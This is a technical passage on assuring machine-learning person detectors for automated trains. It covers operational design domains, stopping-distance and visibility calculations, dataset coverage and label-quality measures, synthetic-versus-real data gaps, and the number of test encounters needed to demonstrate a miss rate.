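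The specification must also define which objects matter. safe.trAIn sorted them into classes such as people, animals, other traffic and fixed objects, and provided for a black list of objects that require a reaction and a white list of those that do not. The operator fills in both lists, which makes sense because the operator knows the line and bears the consequences of unnecessary stops.

*Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026) lists people, animals, vehicles, fallen rocks and lost cargo as obstacles, and cardboard boxes, newspapers, falling snow and umbrellas as things to ignore. A detector that recognises an umbrella must still check whether a person is under it. Such lists can also differ between countries. Draft Swedish rules suggest that a detector must reliably find a human-sized object and disregard paper debris and accumulated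 snow.

No list of objects is ever complete. When Fraunhofer IKS tested a method that flags objects missing from the ODD's list, the method flagged a small signal between two tracks. The specification must therefore define what the train does about an object on neither list. Stopping is the safe choice, but a learned detector may not report the object at all. Yan and Bengtsson point out that a single camera with a trained network cannot detect objects that nobody labelled during training.

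Where the object is matters as much as what it is. Meller and colleagues divide the space ahead of the train into three zones:

| Zone | Position | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The largest area around and ahead of the train | The system identifies and follows objects but takes no immediate action |
| Warning | Closer to the train's clearance profile | The system prepares for precautions or an emergency reaction |
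| Danger | Next to or overlapping the clearance profile | Any object triggers an immediate safety reaction |

The danger zone rule conflicts with the white list. If the train reacts to any object in the danger zone, it stops even for a newspaper. If the white list overrides that rule, the train continues whenever the classifier mistakes a person for a newspaper. The supplier has to decide which rule takes precedence. Choosing the danger zone rule removes this dangerous error but causes more stops.

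### Speed sets the detection distance

The required distance follows from the requirement that the train must stop before it reaches the person. During the reaction time t, which includes processing the images, confirming the detection and building up brake pressure, the train continues at its speed v. It then brakes at the rate b. The detector must report the person at a distance of at least

D = v · t + v² / 2b

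With a reaction time of 2 seconds and the deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared used earlier, the result is:

| Speed | Distance during reaction | Braking distance | Required detection distance | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 22 m | 88 m | 110 m | 18 s |
| 80 km/h | 44 m | 353 m | 400 m | 34 s |
| 120 km/h | 67 m | 794 m | 860 m | 50 s |
| 160 km/h | 89 m | 1,411 m | 1,500 m | 65 s |

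Tripling the speed from 40 to 120 km/h makes the required distance almost eight times as long. Solving the equation for speed gives the limit that a given detection range imposes:

v = √(b²t² + 2bD) − bt

For the lidar with a range of 200 metres, the limit is 55 km/h, slightly below the 60 km/h found without a reaction time.

The calculation also adds attributes to the ODD that are unrelated to perception. On a downhill gradient of 10 metres per kilometre, gravity reduces the deceleration by about 0.1 m/s², and the required distance at 120 km/h grows from 860 to about 990 metres. The ODD therefore needs a gradient limit even if the detector works equally well on every gradient. Wet leaves on the rails have a similar or larger effect on this distance.

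If a camera's image is 2,000 pixels wide and covers an angle of 60 degrees, a person half a metre wide fills about nine pixels across at 110 metres, but only one at 860 metres. A lens with a narrower view helps, but the track may leave the image in a curve.

A small British check, reported by Hunter and colleagues in *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025), illustrates the difficulty. It started from the rule that a driver must be able to see a signal for 4 to 8 seconds before passing it, which is 220 to 440 metres at 125 mph. The team prepared OSDaR23, the German image collection that safe.trAIn also used, for the YOLOv11 detector, then tested the detector on high-resolution images taken 400 metres from green signals. It made no valid detections. The check was minimal, and OSDaR23 focuses on tasks other than reading distant signals, so the result does not show that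 a better-trained detector would fail. But detecting a signal at 400 metres is easier than detecting a person on the track in time to stop. Earlier signals warn a driver that a stop signal is coming, but there is no such warning of a person, whom a train travelling at 125 mph would have to detect from about 2.3 kilometres away.

No detector can overcome the limit shown in the last column of the table. A person who is well away from the track when the train has to begin braking can be on it when the train arrives. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 27 metres in the 18 seconds that a train needs to stop from 40 km/h, and about 75 metres in the 50 seconds it needs from 120 km/h. A warning zone 75 metres wide on each side would include gardens and roads along most suburban lines, so the train would hardly ever run at full speed. The requirement should therefore state which late arrivals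 it excludes, and the risk analysis has to account for them.

### Weather sets another limit

At a level crossing, a fixed detector watches a small area at short range, and engineers can place it beside the track and add lighting. The distance to the object no longer depends on the speed of the train, so the effect of the weather is easier to see. Yan and Bengtsson compare the common sensors:

| Sensor | Effect of weather and light | Other limits |
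|---|---|---|
| Inductive loop in the ground | Very little from heavy rain or fog | Detects metal, so it finds vehicles but not pedestrians or animals |
| Camera | Can perform much worse in bad weather or low light, and often needs lighting at night | A single camera can mistake a shadow for an obstacle |
| Radar | Penetrates fog, rain and dust better than light does | Has a coarser resolution and receives unwanted echoes from buildings or trees |

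In one field comparison, radar detected more obstacles than cameras, especially at long range, but sometimes merged two neighbouring objects into one. Merging them does little harm, because the train has to stop for either.

The permitted weather depends on which object the system must detect. An inductive loop can detect cars in thick fog but cannot detect pedestrians in any weather. An ODD that lists weather and objects separately would not show this dependence.

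On a train, weather and speed combine. Meteorologists define visibility, roughly, as the distance V at which haze or fog reduces contrast to 5%. The share of an object's contrast that remains at distance r is then about

0.05^(r/V)

When visibility is 1,000 metres, the boundary between mist and fog, a person keeps 72% of their contrast at 110 metres and 8% at 860 metres. The same weather can therefore be well inside the ODD at 40 km/h and outside it at 120 km/h. A supplier can use this relation to define the link between speed and visibility, then test whether the detector works at the remaining contrast.

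### Turning limits into application conditions

An ODD describes the conditions in which a system works, but it does not keep the train within them. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, a study of road vehicles, states that if a safety case covers only the ODD, it is complete only if the developer also ensures that the vehicle will not leave the ODD. On a railway, the supplier can build some limits into the train. It relies on the operator or the infrastructure manager to enforce the rest, and passes these on to them as safety-related application conditions, which are binding restrictions on use.

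For an invented person detector on a regional line, the result might look like this:

| Limit in the ODD | What keeps the train within it | Application condition |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of at most 40 km/h | ATP | The infrastructure manager enters 40 km/h as the limit for driverless trains |
| Downhill gradient of at most 10 metres per kilometre | Choice of route | The operator uses the train only on the routes listed in the safety case |
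| Clear view of the track for 125 metres | Maintenance of the line | The infrastructure manager cuts back vegetation on the inside of curves |
| Visibility of at least 300 metres | A sensor on the train | The operator has staff ready to take over when visibility falls below the limit |
| Camera aligned as delivered | Maintenance of the train | The operator checks the alignment at set intervals and after every repair |

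The clear view has to be 125 metres instead of 110 because the permitted gradient lengthens the braking distance.

A train does not always have to stop when it leaves the permitted conditions. Meller and colleagues provide for restricted conditions, such as extreme weather or poor visibility, in which the train slows down, receives additional human supervision or ends automatic operation. Each of these responses needs its own precondition. Slowing down helps only if the detector has been shown to work at that speed in that weather, and human supervision only if the operator has someone available.

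Suppliers could misuse application conditions to make the railway responsible for a problem their component was meant to solve. For example, requiring the operator to keep all people off the track would make a supplier's detector unnecessary, and no operator of an open line could comply. An assessor should therefore check whether the party named in each condition can keep it and would notice a breach.

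The conditions also have to reach the people who must maintain them. Europe's Rail lists the existing safety barriers outside its automatic driving modules as preconditions for safe automated operation. Railways designed these barriers for trains with drivers, so the analysts had to reassess how well each would work without one. They also assumed that the barriers are fully independent of the new modules, an assumption that anyone using the results has to check. The same report gives an example of a failed handover, in which an earlier project identified hazards in version 0.3.0 of the system specification and passed them to the designers with hardly any discussion. Some of the resulting safety gaps were still open in version 1.0.0.

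### How to find the limits

Most projects start by asking experts. For safe.trAIn, Fraunhofer IKS collected road taxonomies and earlier descriptions of the railway, built a prototype, and revised it in workshops with its intended users. It also wrote software to edit and compare ODDs, because no suitable tool existed when the project began. Europe's Rail's *D5.2* (2025) drew on two previous projects and the internal lists of eight companies and research bodies, including Deutsche Bahn, the Swiss and Spanish railways, Alstom and Siemens. Its working group selected 59 situations for perception systems and described each in a common format.

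This work shows that experienced people from different companies considered the listed conditions, but not how many conditions they missed. People with the same training tend to miss the same ones. Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* also reports that there is no guidance on how finely to divide the conditions. "Rain" may be enough for a radar, while a camera may need separate limits for drizzle, heavy rain and drops on the lens.

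Experts can specify operating conditions best where they control the environment. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite a system that checks welds in photographs, for which specialists set limits on brightness, rotation (30 degrees either way) and displacement (5 millimetres). The displacement limit is workable because a factory can control the position of a workpiece that closely, whereas a railway has no such control over the position of a trespasser.

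SACRED, a seven-step method for deriving safety metrics for automated railways, starts with the line instead of the system. *Insights from Railway Professionals* (2025) explains that such metrics are hard to obtain from accident records because serious accidents are rare. The researchers propose an operational domain model, which describes the hazards that any system must expect in a given environment. They see an ODD as describing the hazards that one system can handle, so comparing the two shows what that system still lacks. Starting with the line helps because a supplier who starts with the system may define the ODD around whatever the detector does well.

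Hunter and colleagues build the model for one route at a time, much as a driver has to learn a route before driving it. The surroundings of a line stay the same apart from weather, light and chance obstacles. The researchers divide a journey into states, such as cruising or approaching a station, and mark the changes between states with landmarks they call milestones.

Researchers recorded 25 simulator runs between Swalwell Junction and Newcastle and tried to predict the next power or brake command. A railway professional who knew the route set the weight of each observation in each state, which improved accuracy by about 5% in most states. In the cruising state, accuracy rose from 65–75% to about 80%, and to about 90% when the model was also given the previous command. The experiment supports the view that context matters to driving, but it provides no evidence that the model of the route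 contains all relevant hazards. The professional also adjusted the weights for the best results on that same route.

A different approach is to argue explicitly that the list is complete enough. Weiß, Zeller and colleagues (2024), from Fraunhofer IKS and Siemens, regard an inadequate ODD as a major safety concern for the whole development. Their *Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain* covers how to define and maintain an ODD and what evidence can support the claim that it is sufficiently complete and consistent. They applied the approach to a fully automated railway system. Weiß later led the consortium that wrote DIN DKE SPEC 99004, so the argument and the SPEC are not independent.

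Consistency is easier to show than completeness. A program can find two limits that contradict each other, or an image label that matches no attribute. Completeness has no such test, since nobody has a full list of railway conditions to compare with. "Sufficient" completeness therefore has to mean that the search was thorough and that new conditions have become rare.

A supplier could use the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule, to quantify how much its sample of operating conditions has missed. If N randomly recorded encounters contain n₁ kinds of condition that occurred exactly once, the chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is roughly n₁/N. With 2,000 encounters and ten such kinds, that chance is about 0.5%, or half of safe.trAIn's permitted miss rate. The supplier could then use evidence to judge whether the sample is "sufficient", but the estimate still depends on how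 people define a kind of condition.

Christensen and colleagues, who work at DLR, go furthest and derive the ODD from recorded data. Each recording becomes a point xᵢ whose coordinates are its conditions, such as light and visibility. Around each point they place a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine these into

α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

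and count a condition x as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. If a condition known to lie outside scores too high, the algorithm shrinks the functions that contribute most until it no longer does.

If a supplier has recorded foggy days and clear nights but no foggy nights, separate ranges for light and visibility would still permit foggy nights. If light and visibility both run from 0 to 1 and the bell-shaped functions have a width of 0.3, a foggy night lies at a distance of 1 from both kinds of recording and scores about 0.008, far below any reasonable threshold. The method therefore captures links between attributes that experts find hard to write down. Repeating it with the same data also gives the same result, which is useful to an assessor. The researchers tested it on artificial data and an aviation case, not on a railway.

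However, the resulting region shows where data exist, and the detector may not work everywhere in it. A foggy night falls inside the region once someone includes it among the permitted recordings, even if the detector missed a person in that recording. The threshold is set to limit how often permitted conditions are wrongly excluded, so it mainly limits unnecessary stops, but the dangerous error is to include a condition in which the detector fails. Drawing the ODD around the data also makes it trivial to claim that the data cover it. The method is therefore most useful for checking a list of conditions drawn up by experts, because any condition that they permit but the data leave out needs either new recordings or a tighter limit.

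The limits of the ODD don't show how often each condition occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* links the parts of the railway ODD in a graph of probabilities, because some conditions make others more or less likely. It gives the example that skiers are not expected in hot, dry regions. Such links directly affect the person detector's failure rate. If people take a short cut across the line mainly after dark, night-time performance affects that rate more than it would if they crossed equally often at all hours.

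### Failures that no attribute describes

All these methods describe conditions through attributes that people have chosen, including the data-driven one, whose coordinates someone has to select. The network, however, responds to the image itself. Very many images share the same attribute values, and the ODD can only permit or exclude them together. If the network finds the person in most of these images and fails in the rest, no limit on the chosen attributes can separate the two groups.

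Suppose a detector misses everyone standing in front of a striped noise barrier, and nobody has thought to include barriers as an attribute in the ODD. On the lines where the supplier tested the detector, 0.5% of encounters with people happen in front of such barriers, and it misses 0.3% of the others. Its overall miss rate is 0.8%, which meets the safe.trAIn target. The operator then moves the train to a suburban line where half the encounters happen in front of such barriers. Speed, light, weather and type of line are all within the ODD, but the detector now misses about half of the people.

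Once someone has discovered the problem, they can add noise barriers to the taxonomy. But adding every feature that might matter is not feasible. *Insights from Railway Professionals* calls this the state explosion problem. Just 20 attributes with five values each produce about 95 trillion combinations.

Some features have no name. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues demonstrate an adversarial attack on a network that classifies railway signals. Such attacks can rely on barely visible changes that no expert could list and no operator could avoid. These exact patterns are unlikely to appear in a camera image by chance, but ordinary images may contain other unnamed details that affect the output.

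For this reason, a supplier should limit the ODD to named routes as well as to ranges of weather and speed, at least until it has evidence from several lines. The route-by-route approach of Hunter and colleagues is most convincing here, because a supplier can film every metre of one line in different seasons, which captures its noise barriers even if the supplier doesn't know that they matter. The supplier cannot record in advance the people who will walk onto that line, so it has to use test encounters instead, and checks on the images in service have to catch some of what the tests miss.

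## Showing that the data cover the operating conditions

After writing down the operating conditions, a supplier must collect images of people on the track in those conditions, with separate images for training and testing the detector. Public railway collections now contain tens of thousands of labelled people, but they record few independent encounters, and most of the dangerous ones are staged. Several measures can reveal what a collection lacks, but none gives the probability that the detector will miss someone.

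### From operating conditions to data requirements

The usual vocabulary for data quality in machine learning comes from the ISO/IEC 5259 series of standards. According to Meller and colleagues, the series covers quality measures, requirements for managing quality, and a process for the whole life of the data. Three of its terms matter most here. Data are representative if conditions occur in them in the same proportions as in service. They are complete, for this purpose, if every permitted condition occurs at least once. Labels are accurate if they match what is in the image.

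*Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) works through an example from the French railway SNCF, a system that reads light signals by day and night. The paper defines "day and night" as a range of light levels, or of heights of the sun above the horizon, because a low sun causes flare and changes the shadows. The data specification states what share of the images should fall in each band of sun height. A program then calculates the sun's height for every image from its time and GPS position, and compares the shares with the specification. Engineers have to plan this check before collecting data, since it only works if the camera system records time and position.

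The check allows an error of 10% in each band. If that means ten percentage points, the data could omit a band that makes up 8% of operation and still pass. A supplier should therefore set the tolerance relative to the size of each band.

Most conditions that affect an image do not appear in any high-level requirement. To find them, Picard and colleagues follow the light from the signal to the camera sensor and list everything that can change the image on the way, such as rain, camera vibration, or banked track that tilts the view. For a person detector, the same analysis would include clothing and the train's headlights. The list is provisional because a condition's effect depends on the network, which may not exist yet.

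Representativeness and completeness pull in different directions. If 1% of encounters happen on foggy nights, a representative set of 1,000 encounters contains about ten of them, too few to judge the detector. Picard and colleagues allow other proportions if the supplier justifies them. The supplier can then record 200 foggy-night encounters and 800 others, and correct for the imbalance afterwards:

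PFD = Σ w_c · m_c

Here w_c is the share of encounters in service that happen in condition c, and m_c is the detector's miss rate in that condition. Suppose the detector misses 20% of people on foggy nights and 0.5% otherwise. The plain average over the test set is 4.4%, but the weighted PFD is 0.7%. The shares w_c must be measured on the line because the supplier chose the proportions in the test set.

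### How label errors distort the result

A detector appears better than it is when annotators overlook the same people it misses. Suppose 1,000 people appear in a test, and the annotators and the detector both miss the same ten in deep shadow. If the detector finds everyone else, its measured recall is 100% but its true recall is 99%. Those ten misses alone use up safe.trAIn's 1% allowance. People whom annotators overlook are often hard for a network to find too. In *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*, Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026) excluded a collection of 22,302 pedestrian images from their comparison because its labels were systematically incomplete in all 135 scenes.

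Annotators can also follow a labelling rule that is wrong for the purpose. In RailSem19, a widely used railway collection, plants growing on the track usually carry a track label. Bätz and colleagues trained the same network once on RailSem19 and once on their own images, in which such plants have a vegetation label. They measured the overlap between the area the network marked as low plants and the correct area, as a share of the two areas combined. Training on their own images raised this score from 41.4% to 52.5% over whole images, and from 0.1% to 39.9% between the rails. The two training sets also differ in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole gain. Still, a whole-image score alone would have hidden the first network's almost complete failure between the rails, where accuracy matters most.

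*Landscape of AI safety concerns* turns label accuracy into requirements that an assessor can check. Annotators must pass a test on the labelling rules, and an inspector must review a set percentage of labels. To measure how much a given kind of label error matters, developers also train two copies of the network, one with accurate labels and one with deliberately altered ones, and compare them on accurately labelled test images. Systematic errors are the main concern, since networks often learn well despite random ones. The project's experts set the percentages and limits.

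### Keeping training and test data apart

A camera that takes ten images a second records nearly the same scene ten times. If developers divide these images at random, the test set will contain near-copies of training images, and the test result will overstate performance. Picard and colleagues therefore keep near-identical images together in one set. Bätz and colleagues go further and divide their 2,500 images by place, with 1,500 for training, 500 for tuning and 500 for testing.

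How strictly the training and test data should be separated depends on what will be new in service. If the ODD permits a type of line, the supplier needs to test on lines that are absent from the training data. If it names one route, the supplier can train on images of that route, but should hold back whole days of recordings for the test and use different people or dummies from those in the training data.

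Siemens recorded safe.trAIn's real test data at a railway site in Berlin-Spandau, and the older recordings used for training appear to come from elsewhere. But Siemens had already used the site for other projects, so an assessor would want to confirm that none of the training images came from there.

### Covering combinations of conditions

Suppose the ODD has twelve attributes with five values each. No supplier can stage an encounter for each of the 5¹² (about 244 million) combinations. A common compromise in software testing is to cover every pair of values from different attributes. Twelve attributes form 66 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,650. Each encounter covers 66 of these, so at least 25 encounters are needed, and a few dozen well-chosen ones are enough.

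Test data can cover every pair of attribute values and still miss combinations of three. For example, if the attributes are light (day or night), weather (dry or wet) and posture (standing or lying), four encounters cover all twelve pairs: a person standing on a dry day, lying on a wet day, lying on a dry night and standing on a wet night. None of the four has a person lying on the track on a wet night, which may well be the hardest case. With twelve attributes, fifty encounters can cover at most 11,000 of the 27,500 combinations of three values.

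Full pair coverage therefore shows that every value and pair of values appears in the data, but it is weak evidence of how well the detector performs on them. A detector that misses one person in five on wet nights will still pass a single wet-night test four times out of five. The method suits conventional programs better, because a mistake in the code usually causes a failure every time the same two settings are combined.

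Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, extend the idea by asking for more data where experts consider a condition important. Their measure looks at every choice of k attributes and every possible combination g of their values:

coverage = Σ min(n_g, r_g) / Σ r_g

where n_g is the number of data points with combination g and r_g the number required. The required number is normally the product of the weights that experts give to the values. If night has a weight of 3 and lying a weight of 2, the data need six examples of a person lying down at night, and a seventh adds nothing to the score. Rules can exclude impossible combinations, such as snowfall in a tunnel. For a fixed k, the amount of data needed grows far more slowly with the number of attributes than it does for full coverage.

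safe.trAIn included this measure among its 20 metrics, along with one called "ODD concept coverage", which Meller and colleagues place under explainability instead of data quality. Any measure that starts from the ODD inherits its omissions, so a collection can score 100% without a single striped noise barrier. The supplier should also count encounters instead of images, or a single slow approach to one dummy could satisfy a requirement for a hundred data points.

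### Looking for gaps without named conditions

Siemens Mobility and the Düsseldorf University of Applied Sciences developed two measures that work on the data directly. The first, ECS (equivalent class sets), compares data points in pairs. It needs one measure of distance between inputs, such as images, and another between outputs, such as labels. Each pair then falls into one of four sets:

| Inputs | Outputs | What the pair may indicate |
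|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | A typical case with consistent labels |
| Similar | Different | A wrong label, an outlier or a genuine boundary between classes |
| Different | Similar | Redundancy or an unexpected correlation |
| Different | Different | Usually nothing of concern |

Engineers can also look for points with few close neighbours, which are rare cases that may need more recordings. A collection of 12,000 images contains about 72 million pairs, so they examine graphs of the four sets rather than individual pairs.

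The results depend heavily on the choice of distance measure. A person 110 metres away may fill a few hundred pixels in an image of two million. That image is almost identical, pixel by pixel, to one of the empty track, although their labels rightly differ. ECS would then flag the examples that the detector most needs. A measure that gives more weight to the track area would help, but somebody would have to choose and justify it.

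The second measure, QI², estimates how complicated the relation between inputs and outputs is in each neighbourhood of the data. The task is simple where the output changes in proportion to the input. A sudden jump in the output may mark a class boundary or an error. Its developers demonstrated QI² on handwritten digits, where it found uniform clusters and examples that did not belong. Digits fill most of a small image, so they are a much easier test than images of a distant person beside a railway. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) also note in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that experts have to interpret the three-dimensional histograms QI² produces.

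ECS, projection coverage and the version of QI² for data quality can all guide the next recording campaign, but they cannot give a failure probability because they are calculated without running the detector. Two detectors trained on the same images have the same data scores, even if one misses 1% of people and the other 20%. In the PFD formula, these measures help to show whether the data contain condition c, but they do not give its frequency w_c or the miss rate m_c.

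### What the railway collections contain

Bätz and colleagues compare the public collections recorded from the driver's point of view. The most relevant for detecting people are these:

| Collection | Size | Surroundings | Staged scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RailSem19 | 8,500 images | Stations, urban, suburban and rural lines | No |
| OSDaR23 | 1,534 time steps in 45 sequences | Stations, urban and suburban lines | Yes |
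| RailGoerl24 | 12,205 images | One test centre | Yes |
| OSDaR26 | 15,646 time steps | Stations, urban, suburban and rural lines | Yes |
| RAIL-BENCH | 2,500 images | Stations, urban, suburban and rural lines | Yes |

The OSDaR collections also include infrared, lidar and radar data. Some RAIL-BENCH images come from these collections, so a supplier who trains a model on OSDaR23 and tests it on RAIL-BENCH may unknowingly test it on scenes it was trained on.

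The datasets provide much less evidence than their image counts suggest. *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich et al., 2025) contains 33,556 labelled appearances of people, but all at one site. Even if each of OSDaR23's 45 sequences contained a separate dangerous encounter, one miss would mean a miss rate of 2.2%, so the dataset could not show whether a detector meets safe.trAIn's target. Only three of those sequences show a moving train for at least 100 frames, according to *OSDaR-AR* (Nesti, D'Amico et al., 2026).

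Collecting data from real encounters with dangerous obstacles is slow. Each train meets less than one a year on average, so a fleet of 100 trains would record fewer than 100 a year. Staging such encounters on a working line is dangerous and normally forbidden. Even at the test centre used for RailGoerl24, safety rules often required the train to travel in reverse or stand still during recording.

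### Staged and simulated encounters

safe.trAIn therefore combined staged and synthetic tests. Engineers first described a scenario in words taken from the ODD taxonomy, such as a person crossing in rain. They then gave each parameter a range, and finally chose specific values for one test. An invented example would be a range of 50 to 400 metres for the distance, with a test at 210 metres. For the real recordings, a train equipped with sensors approached dummies of people and cars. A project partner generated synthetic scenes, and other tests altered the weather, brightness or noise in existing images. Late delivery of test data was one reason why the project took three months longer than planned.

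Staged scenes also differ from real ones. A dummy may lack a person's body heat, which an infrared camera detects, and it does not hesitate or turn back at the sound of a train, as a person might.

Nesti and colleagues put virtual people, animals and boulders into real OSDaR23 sequences. They build a simple three-dimensional model of the scene from lidar data, place an object in the model, and render the object from the camera's position. They then adjust the object's brightness and blur, and remove the lidar points it would hide. This produces 1,800 frames in which the object keeps its place and size in the scene as the train approaches, unlike earlier methods that paste a cut-out onto a single image.

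The virtual obstacles are still positioned imprecisely. With the improved method, a reference point was wrong by 19 to 77 pixels on average, depending on the sequence and camera, although shifting the rendered image can correct part of the error. For a person nine pixels wide at 110 metres, an error of that size could change which track they appear to stand on. The obstacles are also close to the front of the train, so the collection is of little use for testing detection at the distances required at line speed.

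### The gap between synthetic and real images

A detector may perform differently on synthetic images because of details that people hardly notice, such as the texture of the ballast. Performance can also differ greatly between real images from different settings. Bätz and colleagues tested two detectors trained on everyday photographs, before and after further training on railway images. The better detector's score for people rose from 54.5 to 71.2 on a standard measure that combines misses and false alarms. This shows that skill at detecting people does not transfer automatically to the railway, although it does not measure the gap between synthetic and real images.

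*SynRailObs* (2025) describes models trained on synthetic obstacles, including rare ones made with an image generator, and tested on real ballasted and ballastless track. It reports consistent performance across distances and weather, which supports using synthetic images for training. To use them as test evidence, a supplier needs to know how results on synthetic scenes differ from results on matching real ones.

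*Landscape of AI safety concerns* sets out two checks, in which developers compare the network's average performance on real and synthetic images and the patterns of activity that the two sets of images produce inside the network. Both differences must stay below limits fixed in advance, and the two sets must contain similar mixes of weather, objects and other conditions.

For a PFD of 1%, the first limit has to be very tight. If the supplier accepts a difference of one percentage point and measures a recall of 99.5% on synthetic images, recall on real ones could be as low as 98.5%, below the required 99%. Equal averages can also hide differences between synthetic and real images, because the detector may fail on different people in the two sets. A stronger test would rebuild each staged encounter in the simulator and compare the results pair by pair.

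Suppliers can measure the gap between synthetic and real images only where they have real images, but they need synthetic ones mainly where they have none. A good match for dummies in daylight does not show that the match holds for a child in fog. Zeller and Schnitzer report that safe.trAIn could not demonstrate sufficient control of the gap, and they knew of no publication that had done so. A miss in a synthetic scene is still useful because it gives engineers a reason to stage the same encounter on real track. A successful detection in a synthetic scene should not count towards the 99% recall until the supplier has shown that the match holds in that condition.

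## Estimating the failure probability by testing

The supplier can run the detector through the test encounters and count the people it misses. If it finds everyone in 299 independent encounters, the supplier can claim with 95% confidence that it misses at most one person in a hundred, which is safe.trAIn's target. For a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the same calculation requires about 30 million hours without a failure. Ordinary traffic supplies dangerous encounters too slowly for either test, so researchers have tried to replace some of the trials with other evidence, but each attempt adds assumptions that an assessor has to check.

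### How many encounters the detector has to pass

Suppose the detector misses a person with probability p in every encounter, and the encounters are independent of each other. It then finds everyone in n encounters with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A detector that is slightly too poor can therefore pass by luck. The supplier makes this unlikely by choosing n large enough to keep the probability at or below a small value a:

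(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ a, which gives n ≥ ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

Statisticians call 1 − a the confidence. For p = 1% and a = 5%, n is 299 after rounding up. The 95% confidence describes the test rather than the detector. About one in twenty detectors that miss exactly 1% of people would pass.

For a limit per hour, the chance of no failure in T hours at a failure rate λ is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to a gives T = −ln(a)/λ, or about 3/λ at 95% confidence. The last column below assumes, as before, that each year a train runs 5,000 hours and has one hazardous encounter with a person.

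| Target | Evidence without a failure | Time in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PFD of 1% | 299 encounters | About 300 train-years |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 3 × 10⁷ hours | About 6,000 train-years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 × 10⁹ hours | About 600,000 train-years |

A fleet of 100 trains would need three years for the first target, 60 years for the second and 6,000 years for the third.

Nobody is on the track for almost all of those hours, so a supplier can save time by staging encounters instead of running the component for that long. At this frequency of encounters, the 10⁻⁷ target again becomes a PFD of 0.05%, and demonstrating it takes 5,990 encounters without a miss. Staging that many would be a large task, but not impossible. The result still depends on the assumed frequency.

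### What a single miss changes

Even a good detector can easily fail a test that allows no misses. A detector that misses 0.5% of people, half the permitted share, gets through 299 encounters only 22% of the time. One that misses 0.1% gets through 74% of the time. The supplier can plan a longer test that allows one miss, for which the condition becomes

(1 − p)ⁿ + n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ a

and n rises from 299 to 473. Allowing two misses raises it to 628.

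The supplier has to choose the test plan before the test begins. If it plans for 299 encounters but extends the test to 473 after one miss, a detector at the 1% limit passes in 7.6% of cases instead of 5%. If it stops at 299 with one miss, it can claim only that the detector misses at most about 1.6% of people. If it retrains the detector on the missed person, it must restart the count because the network's parameters have changed, and it must use new encounters because the old ones have influenced the training.

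*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives a standard formula for planning a test that limits both the risk of rejecting a good detector and the risk of accepting a bad one:

n ≥ ( z₁ · √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) )² / (p₀ − p)²

Here p₀ is the permitted miss rate, p is the rate the supplier expects, and z₁ and z₂ are the values of the normal distribution for the two risks, each 1.645 for a risk of 5%. With a limit of 1%, a supplier that expects a miss rate of 0.5% needs about 3,130 encounters, and one that expects 0.1% needs about 570. Building a better detector is therefore one of the most effective ways to shorten the test.

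A limit on the miss rate across all encounters can hide a high miss rate in one kind of encounter. If only three of the 299 encounters take place on foggy nights, the detector could miss up to 63% of people in those conditions, at the same 95% confidence. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives an example with groups of people. A detector is required to miss at most one person in 10⁸, but it misses light-skinned people at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and dark-skinned people at 2 × 10⁻⁸. If both groups are equally common, the average roughly meets the requirement, although the rate for dark-skinned people is twice the limit. To show a PFD of at most 1% in each of ten groups or conditions, the supplier needs 299 encounters in each, or 2,990 in all.

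### Why a thousand images are not a thousand trials

Suppose a supplier films 30 approaches to a person, with 100 images in each, and the detector finds the person in all 3,000 images. The formula gives an upper limit of 0.1% if n is the number of images (3,000) and 9.5% if n is the number of approaches (30). The second limit is more accurate because, as with recall per image, results within one approach are far from independent.

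Survey statisticians estimate this loss from the correlation ρ between results in the same group:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where m is the number of results in each group. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 images are worth about 59 independent trials. If ρ is 1, they are worth 30.

The same problem affects a detector's successive decisions. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count each decision by a car's safety monitor as one trial and acknowledge that these trials are at best approximately independent. In their invented example log, six consecutive decisions cover an approach from 24.6 to 20.9 metres, apparently to the same object. A railway assessor should count those six decisions as one encounter.

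Separate encounters can also be dependent. If a supplier stages 300 encounters, 30 at each of ten sites, and results at the same site have a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 encounters provide about as much information as 77 independent ones. If the component misses none of them, the upper limit on its failure probability is roughly 3.8%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent encounters would give.

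### The limits that two papers set in 1993

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. Both concern software for systems such as airliners, where the usual limit is about 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini calculate that if an observer knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing, the probability that it survives another s hours is t/(t + s). After 10,000 hours without failure, it has only an even chance of surviving another 10,000. To expect a billion hours without failure, the observer must either have watched the program for about that long or have had very strong grounds for confidence before the test. They also examine whether other evidence could supply those grounds, including a good development process, redundancy and the record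 of earlier products, and conclude that none of it comes close to justifying a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

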